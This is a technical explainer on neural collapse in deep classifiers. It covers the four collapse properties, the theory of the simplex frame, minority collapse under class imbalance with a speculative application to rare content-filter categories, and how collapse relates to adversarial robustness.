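# Neural collapse and the fragility of classification and refusal boundaries

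## What is neural collapse?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that emerges in neural network classifiers when training continues after the network already labels every training example correctly. The network's internal representations of the training examples in each category converge towards a single point, and the points for different categories move into a symmetrical arrangement in which each is equally far from all the others. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found the pattern in standard image classifiers and named it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, contrast neural collapse with model collapse, the decline of generative models over repeated rounds of training on AI-generated data. Neural collapse also differs from mode collapse, in which a generative model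 produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data.

### A classifier in two parts

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one of K labels. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, K is ten and the labels include "cat", "truck" and "frog". The network uses nearly all of its layers to turn the picture x into a list of p numbers, where p is often several hundred. This list is called the feature, h(x), and we can think of it as a point in p-dimensional space.

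The final layer is much simpler. For each class k it has a list of p weights, wₖ, and one extra number, bₖ, and it computes the score wₖ·h(x) + bₖ. The network picks the class with the highest score. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, write the whole classifier as a feature map followed by a linear rule. A linear rule can only separate classes with flat boundaries. If cats and dogs are mixed together in feature space, no choice of final weights will separate them, so the earlier layers have to produce features that a flat boundary can separate.

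Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the network's scores into probabilities and equals −ln(q) when the correct class gets probability q. If the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat", more than for any other label, it classifies the photograph correctly, but the loss is still 0.51. At a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the training error has reached zero, and practitioners commonly go on training through this stretch, called the terminal phase of training. The network's geometry can still improve during this phase, even though its accuracy on the training examples cannot.

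### The four properties

For K classes with n training examples each, let hₖᵢ be the feature of example i in class k, μₖ the average feature of class k, and μ the average over all classes. The centred class mean mₖ = μₖ − μ gives the position of class k relative to the centre of all the features. Neural collapse consists of four statements about these quantities, labelled NC1 to NC4. Each describes a limit, so each has a metric that should fall towards zero as training continues.

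NC1 is the shrinking of each class to a point: hₖᵢ approaches μₖ for every training example. To measure it, let S be the within-class covariance, the average of (hₖᵢ − μₖ)(hₖᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ over all examples, and let B be the between-class covariance, the average of mₖmₖᵀ over the classes. The usual metric is

NC1 metric = (1/K) · tr(S B⁺)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which B generally lacks because K centred means span at most K − 1 dimensions. The formula amounts to a ratio of the scatter inside classes to the scatter between them. For two classes on a line, with means at −1 and +1, B equals 1. If the features scatter around their means with a standard deviation of 0.5, then S is 0.25 and the metric is 0.125. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it drops to 0.005. Doubling every feature changes nothing, since S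 and B grow together.

B⁺ is zero in every direction along which the class means do not differ, so the metric excludes scatter in those directions. With ten classes and 512-dimensional features, it covers at most nine of the 512 dimensions. Some researchers use a different ratio. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) divides tr(S) by tr(B), which includes scatter in all directions, so "NC1" values should not be compared across studies without checking the formula.

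NC2 concerns where the class means go. All the centred means acquire the same length, and every pair of them acquires the same cosine:

cos(mⱼ, mₖ) = −1/(K − 1) for every j ≠ k

Vectors with these two properties form a simplex frame. Papyan, Han and Donoho tracked NC2 with three quantities: the standard deviation of the lengths ‖mₖ‖ divided by their average, the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs, and the average of |cos(mⱼ, mₖ) + 1/(K − 1)|. Later studies tend to combine these into one number, the distance between the table of all inner products of the class means and that of a perfect simplex frame, after rescaling both.

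NC3 ties the final layer to the features. Let M be the matrix with the centred means as its columns and W the matrix with the weight vectors wₖ as its rows. Up to overall scale the two become the same object:

Wᵀ/‖W‖ = M/‖M‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The metric is the distance between the two sides, and the 2020 study squares it. Without squaring, the distance is 0 when the two matrices match perfectly and √2 (about 1.41) when they are at right angles. Before training, we expect a value near √2.

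NC4 describes the resulting decision. For a feature z, the class with the highest score is also the class whose mean lies closest to z:

argmaxₖ (wₖ·z + bₖ) = argminₖ ‖z − μₖ‖

The metric is the share of examples on which the two rules give different labels. NC4 mostly follows from the other properties, as Mixon and colleagues show in a short argument. Suppose the overall mean μ is zero and the offsets bₖ are all equal. The squared distance from z to μₖ is ‖z‖² − 2 z·μₖ + ‖μₖ‖². The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last, so the closest mean is the one with the largest inner product z·μₖ. Under NC3, wₖ is the same positive multiple of μₖ for every class, so the class with the closest mean also has the largest score.

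### Building the simplex frame

With two classes, the centred means point in opposite directions and the cosine between them is −1. With three classes, they can be drawn as the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin of a plane, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The inner product of the first corner with either of the others is −1/2, and that of the last two is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. Each corner is at distance 1 from the origin, so these inner products are cosines, and every pair is 120 degrees apart.

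A fourth class needs a third dimension. The four class vectors can point to alternate corners of a cube, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which form a regular tetrahedron. Each vector has length √3 and any two have inner product −1, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5 degrees.

The general construction starts with K unit vectors, one along each axis of a K-dimensional space, and subtracts their average, the vector with 1/K in every position. Each resulting vector has squared length 1 − 1/K, and any two have inner product −1/K, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/(K − 1). The vectors sum to zero, so they fit into K − 1 dimensions. They do not fit into fewer, so a network whose features have fewer than K − 1 dimensions cannot form the frame.

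The simplex frame separates the class vectors as widely as any arrangement with equal angles can. If K unit vectors share a common cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), and the simplex frame attains that bound. The corresponding angle approaches 90 degrees as K grows. It is 96.4 degrees for ten classes, 90.6 for a hundred and 90.06 for a thousand.

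The full name of the object is a simplex equiangular tight frame. "Tight frame" means that the vectors cover their space evenly. If you project any unit vector onto each of them and add up the squared lengths, the total is the same in every direction (3/2 for the triangle). For frames in general, "equiangular" means only that the cosine between every pair of vectors has the same absolute value. Mixon and colleagues point out that reversing one vector of such a frame produces another equiangular tight frame, but the reversal would violate NC2, which requires each class mean to point away from the others.

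### The 2020 experiments

Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three kinds of network on each of seven standard image datasets, for 21 pairings in total. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FashionMNIST contains items of clothing, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain small photographs of objects and animals, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories. The networks were VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, which adds shortcuts around groups of layers; and DenseNet, in which each layer of a block also receives the outputs of the layers before it.

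The training recipe was conventional for its time. The researchers used cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights a little after each small batch of images and carries part of each step over into the next. They added weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Training ran for 350 passes through the data (300 on ImageNet), well past the point of zero error, with two tenfold cuts in step size along the way. Two choices made the setting cleaner than everyday practice. The researchers gave every class the same number of examples, discarding some where necessary, and they used no data augmentation, the common technique of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. Augmentation increases the scatter within classes and hinders NC1, which is why Rupa leaves it out too.

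For each pairing, they plotted the metrics against the number of training passes and marked where training error first reached zero. The plots show that the class means became more equal in length, as did the weight vectors; the cosines approached −1/(K − 1); the distance between W and M shrank; and the NC1 metric fell on a logarithmic scale. For NC4, they measured how often the network's answer on test images differed from the class with the nearest training-set mean, and this share also fell. The metrics trended downward throughout, including after training error reached zero.

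Papyan and colleagues inferred three benefits from this geometry: better performance on new data, better robustness (including to deliberately chosen disturbances of the input) and better interpretability. As evidence for the first, they found that test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when training error first reached zero in most of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of about 0.35 percentage points. Intuitively, if the feature of a new image is a slightly displaced copy of its class mean, a regular simplex gives it the best chance of still being closest to the right mean. The case for interpretability rests on NC4, since "choose the nearest class mean" is a simple rule.

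### How complete is the collapse?

The 2020 study presented its results as curves, but *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers. It followed the 2020 set-up with a nine-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST. Under stochastic gradient descent, the NC1 metric fell by 99.3%, to 0.05. The NC2 metric fell by only 63%, to 0.29, and the NC3 metric by 75%, to 0.35. An NC3 value of 0.35 still means close alignment between the weights and the class means, with a cosine of about 0.94, up from near zero at the start.

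The same unevenness appears in a quite different set-up. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained plain networks with six wide hidden layers, using squared error instead of cross-entropy, and averaged the results over ten random starts.

| Dataset | NC1 metric, start → end | NC2 metric, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 |
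| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 |

NC1 shrinks by a factor of roughly 300 to 37,000, and NC2 by a factor of 2.6 to 6.7. The classes become very tight clusters relative to the gaps between them. Their arrangement is close to a symmetric simplex but not exactly one, so arguments that need an exact simplex deserve some caution. In the same networks, NC4 starts at about 0.9, which is what two unrelated rules would give with ten classes, and falls to below 0.001.

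The NC4 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In more than 3,900 training runs, Zhao and colleagues found NC4 satisfied whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other three metrics had fallen, and they dropped it from their main analysis. They also found that a network can have some of the remaining properties without the others. Their best run with AdamW, a training algorithm widely used for language models, reached the lowest NC2 value of the four algorithms they compared (0.14) and tied for the lowest NC1 (0.01), but its NC3 stayed at 0.49. The features had collapsed, but the final weights had not lined up with them. Calling a network "collapsed" therefore does not specify which of the four properties it has.

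There is also no agreed threshold for collapse. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the theory, counts a network as collapsed if all four metrics tend to zero, but real training stops after finitely many steps and the metrics level off above zero. Rupa uses a working criterion of NC1 below 0.01 for most networks. Training with cross-entropy alone never met it in that set-up. NC1 stayed above 0.076 through 600 passes, although training accuracy had been at 100% since the tenth, and it came down only after a switch to squared error. Zhao and colleagues take what seems a sounder approach and measure degrees of collapse, on a scale from an untrained network to the lowest values in their experiments.

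These figures all describe the network's training examples. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about their follow-up work on squared error, Han, Papyan and Donoho said that collapse also occurs on test data, but much more slowly. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, a 2024 article on the geometry of neural representations, states that inspection of deep networks' feature layers does not support the stronger claim that each class becomes one point and its internal variation stops mattering. The disagreement is probably due in part to differences in how the networks are trained and what data they are tested on. A network that trained with augmentation, stopped early or faces new images will keep a good deal of scatter within each class, and most networks in use meet at least one of these conditions.

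### Three failures that collapse might predict

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the network's output. In an image, it can be a pattern too faint for a person to see, yet enough to change the network's label from "cat" to "truck".

An out-of-distribution input comes from a source or class that the training data did not contain, such as a photograph of a violin given to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles. The classifier has no label for violins, but it will still assign the photograph an animal or vehicle label unless its designers have added a way to abstain.

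A linear probe is a new linear classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen features to test what information those features contain. If a probe can tell apart two breeds of dog in a network that was trained to label both as "dog", the features still contain information about breed.

Refusal is when a language model declines a request, typically because the request is harmful. Developers train models to do this, usually after the models have learned to write fluent text. To refuse, a model must treat some requests differently from others, much as a classifier does.

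Neural collapse gives some reason to expect three kinds of failure, though the geometry alone does not establish any of them. First, the network may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The class means are far apart in feature space, but a tiny change to the pixels may be enough to move an image's features from one mean to another. Second, the network may fail on out-of-distribution inputs. Because it has learned to map everything to one of K points, it may also map an object from none of its classes, such as a violin, to one of them, or it may have discarded detail that a new task would need. Third, a small edit might remove a whole class, because each class occupies a single point matched by a single weight vector, and altering that one direction might be enough.

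## Why does training produce this geometry, and what happens to rare classes?

The usual training objective contains no term for the angles between classes. Cross-entropy depends on each example's scores, and weight decay depends on the size of the weights. To explain why a simplex frame appears anyway, theorists study a much simpler problem that keeps the network's last layer and replaces all the layers before it.

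### Features as free variables

In a real network, the feature h(x) is the result of many layers acting on the image x. In the unconstrained features model, which Mixon and colleagues introduced, each training example's feature is a list of numbers that training can adjust directly, as if it were another set of weights. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, justify the shortcut by the size of modern networks, which have enough parameters to place the features of their training examples almost anywhere. Mixon and colleagues' version used squared error. Zhu and colleagues used cross-entropy with weight decay, which gives an objective of this form:

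minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(W hₖᵢ + b, k) + (α/2)‖W‖² + (β/2)‖H‖² + (γ/2)‖b‖²

Here N is the number of training examples, ℓ is the cross-entropy for an example of class k, and H is the matrix whose columns are the N features. The constants α, β and γ set the strength of the penalties. Without penalties the solution would grow without bound, because once the model classifies every example correctly, doubling all the scores still lowers the cross-entropy. The penalty on H stands in for weight decay in the missing layers, on the reasoning that large features need large weights.

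Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, arrived independently at nearly the same problem. Instead of using penalties, their layer-peeled model separately caps the average squared length of the weight vectors and that of the features. The derivation is heuristic and assumes that the features a network can reach under weight decay fill a region limited only by total squared length. The result depends on this assumption, since they proved that with three or more classes, a cap on any other power of the features' entries gives a minimum that is not neural collapse.

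### Why the minimum is a simplex frame

If every class has n examples and the features have at least K − 1 dimensions, then every minimum has collapsed features, class means in a simplex frame, and weights aligned with the means. Zhu et al. and Fang et al. prove this by finding a lower bound on the loss that only this arrangement attains. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2024) uses a reformulation that makes it easier to see why the result holds.

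Replacing each feature in a class with the class average cannot raise the average cross-entropy loss, because the scores are a linear function of the feature and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. If the features differ, the replacement also lowers the penalty on their squared length. For example, two one-dimensional features at 1 and 3 have an average squared length of 5, while two features at 2 have an average squared length of 4. Scatter within a class therefore raises the penalty without lowering the loss, which gives NC1. This argument applies to each class separately, so it also holds when the classes differ in size.

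The angles come from symmetry. Let Z be the table of scores W hₖᵢ for all the examples. Many pairs of weights and features produce the same table, and the pair with the smallest penalty has a penalty of √(αβ) times the sum of Z's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along each of its independent directions. Written in terms of Z, the task is a convex problem with exactly one minimum. If the classes are the same size, exchanging the roles of any two, say "cat" and "dog", does not change the total loss, so the new table is also a minimum. Since there is only one minimum, the exchange must leave the table unchanged. Each example therefore has one score for its own class and a single common score for all the others. Adding the same number to all of an example's scores does not change the cross-entropy, and the penalty is smallest when the scores sum to zero.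 Each wrong class's score is then −1/(K − 1) times the right class's score, which is the pattern of inner products in a simplex frame.

The penalties also align the weights with the means. Two parallel vectors of length 2 give a score of 4, and their squared lengths add up to 8. Parallel vectors of lengths 1 and 4 give the same score, but their squared lengths add up to 17. If the vectors are not parallel, at least one has to be longer to reach the same score. The total penalty is therefore smallest when each weight vector points the same way as its class mean. The balance between α and β only affects how long the weights are relative to the features.

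Weight decay determines the size of the frame but not its shape. Hong and Ling show that the frame shrinks to zero when λ = √(αβ) reaches √n/N, and they give a formula for its size below that point. For ten classes, the formula implies that the correct class gets a probability of 0.55 when λ is half the critical value, 0.91 when it is a tenth and 0.99 when it is a hundredth.

Zhu and colleagues showed that, in their model, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a simplex frame or a saddle, from which the loss falls in at least one direction. A method that escapes saddles therefore ends at a simplex frame. If the final weights always form a simplex frame, they don't need to be learned. They tested this by fixing the last layer of a ResNet18 as a simplex frame from the start and setting the number of feature dimensions equal to the number of classes. Memory use fell by over 20% with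 no loss of accuracy.

Training can take a long time to reach the minimum, though. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gave the first proof that continuous gradient descent on cross-entropy reaches neural collapse in this model, even without weight decay. The proof requires classes of equal size, a number of classes that is a power of two, and a special family of starting points. With eight or more classes, training from some of these starting points first moves away from the simplex frame and can stay near a saddle point for arbitrarily long. Ordinary small random starting weights tend to avoid this. Hong and Ling, however, found that real networks did not reliably collapse without weight decay. The two results may well be compatible, since convergence slows down exponentially and a training run of normal length might not show collapse.

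### Does the argument survive in deep networks?

The unconstrained features model leaves out the training data. In a real network, moving an example's feature to a chosen place requires particular weights in the earlier layers, and the regularization penalty on those weights depends on the data. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) addressed this objection in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They proved that as ResNets and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, gain layers, the global minima of their full training loss approach those of an unconstrained features model. With L blocks of layers, the remaining distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L.

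The proof relies on the shortcuts around each block, which let a block make only a small change to its input. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by eᵃ. Each of its L blocks can multiply it by 1 + a/L, and the product approaches eᵃ as L grows. The weight penalty is the sum of L terms of (a/L)², or a²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. A very deep network can therefore place features almost anywhere with almost no weight penalty, as the unconstrained features model assumes. Súkeník and colleagues construct such a network, in which separate groups of blocks each move one training example to its place in the frame.

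Their theorem requires classes of equal size, a normalisation step called LayerNorm that rescales the features, and a single label for each distinct input. The last condition excludes ordinary language-model pretraining, where the same words can have many continuations. A separate version of the theory covers that case. For blocks with two layers of weights, the standard design in transformers, the theorem also requires weight decay outside the final layer to be weaker in deeper networks. In the multiplication example, each block's factor becomes 1 + x², so x has to be √(a/L), and the sum of the squares equals a for any number of blocks. Súkeník and colleagues describe a dataset on which collapse fails if this weight decay stays constant as depth increases.

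The theorem is also about the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. The paper therefore reports experiments on networks with 2 to 34 blocks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Collapse became tighter as depth increased, but some of the language runs were unstable, and the results include only those that converged.

Without shortcuts, depth can have the opposite effect. Súkeník and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when the model keeps several layers above the free features and has more than two classes, the best solutions are no longer collapsed. Solutions that use fewer directions can achieve a lower loss. For example, a simplex frame for ten classes occupies nine directions, but a linear rule can also separate ten points spaced evenly around a circle, which occupy only two.

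When all layers are linear, adding depth can make the circle's penalty lower than the simplex frame's. If L matrices multiply to give the score table, their smallest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of σ^(2/L) over the table's singular values σ. To put each class ahead of its nearest rival by a margin of 1, the frame needs nine singular values of 1, and the circle needs two of about 26. With two matrices (the features and the final layer), the sum is 9 for the frame and 52 for the circle. With five matrices, it is still 9 for the frame but only 7.4 for the circle. Shortcuts remove the frame's disadvantage at greater depth, because extra blocks with all their weights at zero pass the frame through without adding to the penalty.

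### Minority collapse

Real datasets rarely have classes of equal size. In OntoNotes, a collection of text with grammatical labels, some labels have over a hundred times as many examples as others. Averaging still shrinks each class to a point, but the symmetry argument applies only among classes of the same size.

Fang and colleagues solved the layer-peeled model numerically for data in which each common class has R times as many examples as each rare class. They found that the rare classes' weight vectors move closer together as R grows and become identical at some finite R, which they call minority collapse. The network then gives all the rare classes equal probability on any input, so it can only guess among them. Intuitively, this happens because the common classes supply nearly all the examples and the model limits the overall size of the weights. Using the weights to separate the common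 classes lowers the average loss much more than using them to separate the rare ones. Fang and colleagues proved that the vectors merge as R tends to infinity, but they found the finite threshold only numerically.

Hong and Ling later derived the exact threshold for the version with penalties. The rare classes merge when

λ > √m/N

If the rare classes have already merged, separating them slightly lowers the loss at a rate of √m/N and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. When λ is larger, separating them would increase the total of loss and penalty, so they stay merged. In terms of the imbalance R, the classes merge once R reaches (1/(λ√m) − Q)/P.

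With five common and five rare classes, 100 images in each rare class and λ = 0.005, the formula gives R = 3, or 300 images in each common class. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with these settings, and the rare classes merged at about that point. This ratio is low because λ was high. With λ ten times smaller, the formula gives R = 39. The model was less accurate for the merging of all ten classes, which happened sooner than it predicts. The total amount of data also matters. If λ falls in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows, the geometry moves back towards a simplex frame even though R stays the same, but the distortion shrinks only as 1/log N.

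With ordinary weight decay, the effect appeared only at far more extreme ratios. Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with seven common classes showed the effect only at R = 5,000, which leaves one image in each rare class. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

They also measured the effect on accuracy, by giving each rare FashionMNIST class six images and each common class 6,000. The networks did worse on the rare classes than when every class had six images, although the rare classes' own training data had not become any smaller. The usual remedy is oversampling, which repeats the rare examples during training. In the layer-peeled model, repeating them w times has the same effect as having w times as many, so w = R restores the simplex frame. In the real networks, more oversampling did widen the angles between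 the rare classes' weight vectors, and accuracy on those classes improved:

| Network | Common classes, out of ten | Rare-class accuracy without oversampling | With the best oversampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% |

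These figures slightly overstate the benefit of oversampling, because Fang and colleagues tried four rates and reported the one with the best test accuracy. The rate of 1,000, which fully balances the classes, was never the best. Repeating six images a thousand times can restore the angles, but it adds no information about the class.

### A geometry in which rare classes stay apart

In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) studied the same kind of imbalance in the limit where the penalties shrink to zero, and found that the rare classes do not merge at any finite ratio. In this limit, the problem becomes finding the smallest weights and features that score each example's own class at least 1 higher than every other class. They proved that the solution gives the right class a score of 1 − 1/K and each of the others −1/K, whatever the class sizes. They call this geometry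 simplex-encoded-labels interpolation, or SELI.

Common and rare classes have equal margins in this solution, but the weights and features behind those margins are lopsided. When half the classes are rare, the cosine between two rare classes' weight vectors simplifies to

(s − 2)/(s + K − 2), where s = √((R + 1)/2)

For ten classes, this gives an angle of 96 degrees when the classes are balanced, 88 degrees at R = 10, 70 degrees at R = 100 and 48 degrees at R = 1,000. By the length formulas, common classes at R = 100 have weight vectors about 2.4 times as long as those of rare classes, and features about a third as long. The weights also no longer line up with the class means, so imbalance breaks NC3 as well as NC2, but NC1 still holds.

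To test the prediction, Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with class imbalance ratios up to 100. The networks' geometry was closer to SELI than to a simplex frame. The match to SELI was worse at the highest ratio, and worse for features than for weights, mainly because of the rare classes' features.

The SELI and minority collapse results differ because they assume different strengths of regularisation. Rare classes merge when the penalty is strong enough that mislabelling their examples adds less to the total loss than separating them would. SELI describes the limit as the penalty goes to zero, where the network labels every training example correctly, which is impossible if two classes have identical weight vectors. Hong and Ling's threshold is consistent with both results. For a given dataset, the rare classes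 stay apart if λ is small enough, and for a given λ and m, they merge if R is large enough. A network in the terminal phase of training, with no training errors, therefore cannot have undergone full minority collapse.

### Would rare safety categories merge?

This might also apply to safety. A content filter might have many training examples of insults and very few of requests about nerve agents or radiological weapons. If the rare categories merged, the filter could not tell them apart.

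The filter might still flag two kinds of weapon even if it confuses them with each other, because minority collapse merges rare classes with one another, and for some range of λ the merged group remains distinct from the common classes. The danger is greater at more extreme imbalance ratios. In some of Fang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the rare classes fell below 10% because the networks assigned many of those images to common classes. If a filter has only two classes, harmful and harmless, there is no second rare class for the first to merge with. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, for two classes, the zero-penalty geometry at every imbalance ratio is the same as for balanced data.

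The regularisation would also have to exceed the threshold. For a filter with a million training examples and 100 in each rare category, the formula gives a threshold of λ = 0.00001. A weight decay setting above that number does not necessarily exceed the threshold, because λ also reflects the penalty on the features, which ordinary training applies only indirectly, through the earlier layers. To test their threshold, Hong and Ling had to switch off normal weight decay and penalise the features directly, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues say it is unclear how to convert one setting into the other. Oversampling, or starting from a model whose features already distinguish the two topics, would probably make merging even less likely.

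All three groups drew their rare classes from standard image datasets. None measured minority collapse in a safety filter or in a language model's refusals, so it is a hypothesis that rare harms would merge. It would be fairly easy to test in a filter with a separate output for each category by checking whether the rare categories' weight vectors are unusually close together.

### The missing inputs

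More basically, the unconstrained features model defines features only for the training examples, so it cannot generalise to new ones, as Mixon and colleagues point out. It also cannot describe an adversarial perturbation, because it has no image x to perturb. Two networks with the same collapsed training features and the same final weights are identical in the model, even if changing a few pixels would barely move the feature in one network but carry it into another class in the other. The theorem for ResNets and transformers does include inputs, but it describes only where the training examples end up, not where nearby images do.

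## Is a collapsed classifier harder or easier to fool?

The unconstrained features model contains no images, so only experiments on real networks can show how collapse affects adversarial robustness, a network's ability to keep the right label under adversarial perturbations. The first such experiment came with the discovery itself. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho took 100 test images for each of their 21 pairings of network and dataset and attacked them with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that alters a network's label. It treats the decision boundaries near the image as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The measure of robustness is the average of

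‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖

where r(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for image x. A value of 0.1 means that the attacker has to add a pattern a tenth as large as the image itself. Between the point where training error first reached zero and the end of training, this measure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the pairings. Most of the improvement over the whole of training came in this terminal phase.

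The median gain of 0.0252 is small. The researchers standardised their images before training, and the colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 63 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the gain is about 1.6 brightness levels per colour value. The mean is ten times the median, which implies that a few pairings account for most of the total gain.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. Collapse and robustness increased over the same stretch of training, but the loss also fell and the weights changed, and either might have made the networks harder to fool. Isolating the effect of collapse would require comparing networks with the same accuracy and loss but different degrees of collapse.

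Papyan and colleagues had a reason to expect the improvement. If you recover x from y = Mx, and M has singular values of 1 and 0.01, an error of 0.01 in y in the weak direction becomes an error of 1 in x. If both singular values are 1, the error stays at 0.01. The nonzero singular values of a simplex frame are all equal, so it does not amplify noise in some directions more than in others. But as they note, this stability is in the last layer, and an attacker changes the pixels, which pass through all the other layers first. In the 2022 interview with AIhub, the researchers still listed predicting adversarial robustness from collapse as future work.

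### Margins in feature space and in pixel space

How far an image's feature lies from the nearest decision boundary is its feature margin. How far the image itself lies from the nearest image with a different label is its input margin, which is what matters to an attacker. The Lipschitz constant of the feature map connects the two. It is the smallest number L for which

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

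In other words, L is the most that the network can stretch any distance. If an image's feature is at distance m from the boundary, a perturbation smaller than m/L cannot carry it across, so

input margin ≥ m / L

Take ten classes whose means form a simplex frame of unit vectors. Any two means are √(20/9), or 1.49, apart, and the boundary between them lies halfway, at 0.745. If L is 100, the guaranteed radius is only about 0.0075. With colour values running from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by two brightness levels out of 255. If L is 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.745, a hundred times larger, although the simplex is exactly the same. (The formula gives only a guarantee. L describes the worst stretch anywhere, so the true input margin of a particular image can be much larger.)

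Collapse fixes the margin in feature space, relative to the size of the frame, but barely constrains the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the two closest training images from different classes are 10 apart in pixel space. A fully collapsed network has to send them to points 1.49 apart, so L must be at least 0.149, and the guaranteed radius can be at most 0.745/0.149 = 5, half the distance between the images. Some feature map attains this bound, because by Kirszbraun's theorem any assignment of features to a finite set of images extends to all other images without increasing the Lipschitz constant. But L has no upper limit, since a map can send every training image to its class mean and still vary wildly between training images. A network can therefore collapse perfectly on the training images and have anywhere from almost no robustness around them to the best possible.

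Knowing L for ordinary networks would help, but L is difficult to estimate. *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* describes networks that learn to preserve distances between inputs. They were somewhat more robust on MNIST, and the proposed explanation is that preserving distances keeps L small. According to the paper, L is unclear for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and it may be small everywhere except at a few breaking points.

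Proofs of robustness sometimes cover only the feature margin. Papyan and colleagues proved that, when small random noise is added to the features, no arrangement of class means of limited length gives fewer errors than a simplex frame. As the noise variance σ² shrinks, the error rate falls roughly as exp(−β/σ²), with β = K/(4(K − 1)). For ten classes, β is 0.278, half the square of the 0.745 above. The noise in this theorem is random and never passes through the network.

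A more recent example uses a different geometry. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, reserve a separate block of feature coordinates for each class and penalise activity outside it, which makes the class means perpendicular. They prove a "certified" margin of

τ = min over k ≠ y of (w_y · h) / ‖w_y − wₖ‖

where y is the correct class. For unit vectors this is 1/√2, or 0.707. The perturbation in the proof is added to the feature h, so turning τ into a guarantee about images would still require dividing by L. Samanta and colleagues report that their networks did better than standard ones under adversarial attacks, but this corollary cannot explain why.

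The exact angles between class means have little effect on the margin. The simplex frame's margin of 0.745 is only 5% larger than the 0.707 for perpendicular means, and with a hundred classes the advantage falls to 0.5%. If collapse helps at all in feature space, most of the help must come from each class shrinking to a point.

### What an attack does to the features

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether the simplex survives an attack. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained for 400 passes through the training data, long enough to reach the terminal phase, and repeated each experiment three times.

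The attack was projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes an image in small steps. Each step moves every colour value up or down by 2/255, whichever raises the loss, and then limits the total change to 8/255 per value. Ten steps reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks to 0%. An attack this strong can easily overcome a gain like the median gain of 2020. For comparison, Su and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255.

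The collapse metrics on images with random noise were so close to those on clean images that the researchers left the noisy-image curve out of their plots. On adversarially perturbed images, the collapse disappeared. Features of images with the same true label no longer clustered, and the class averages no longer formed a simplex.

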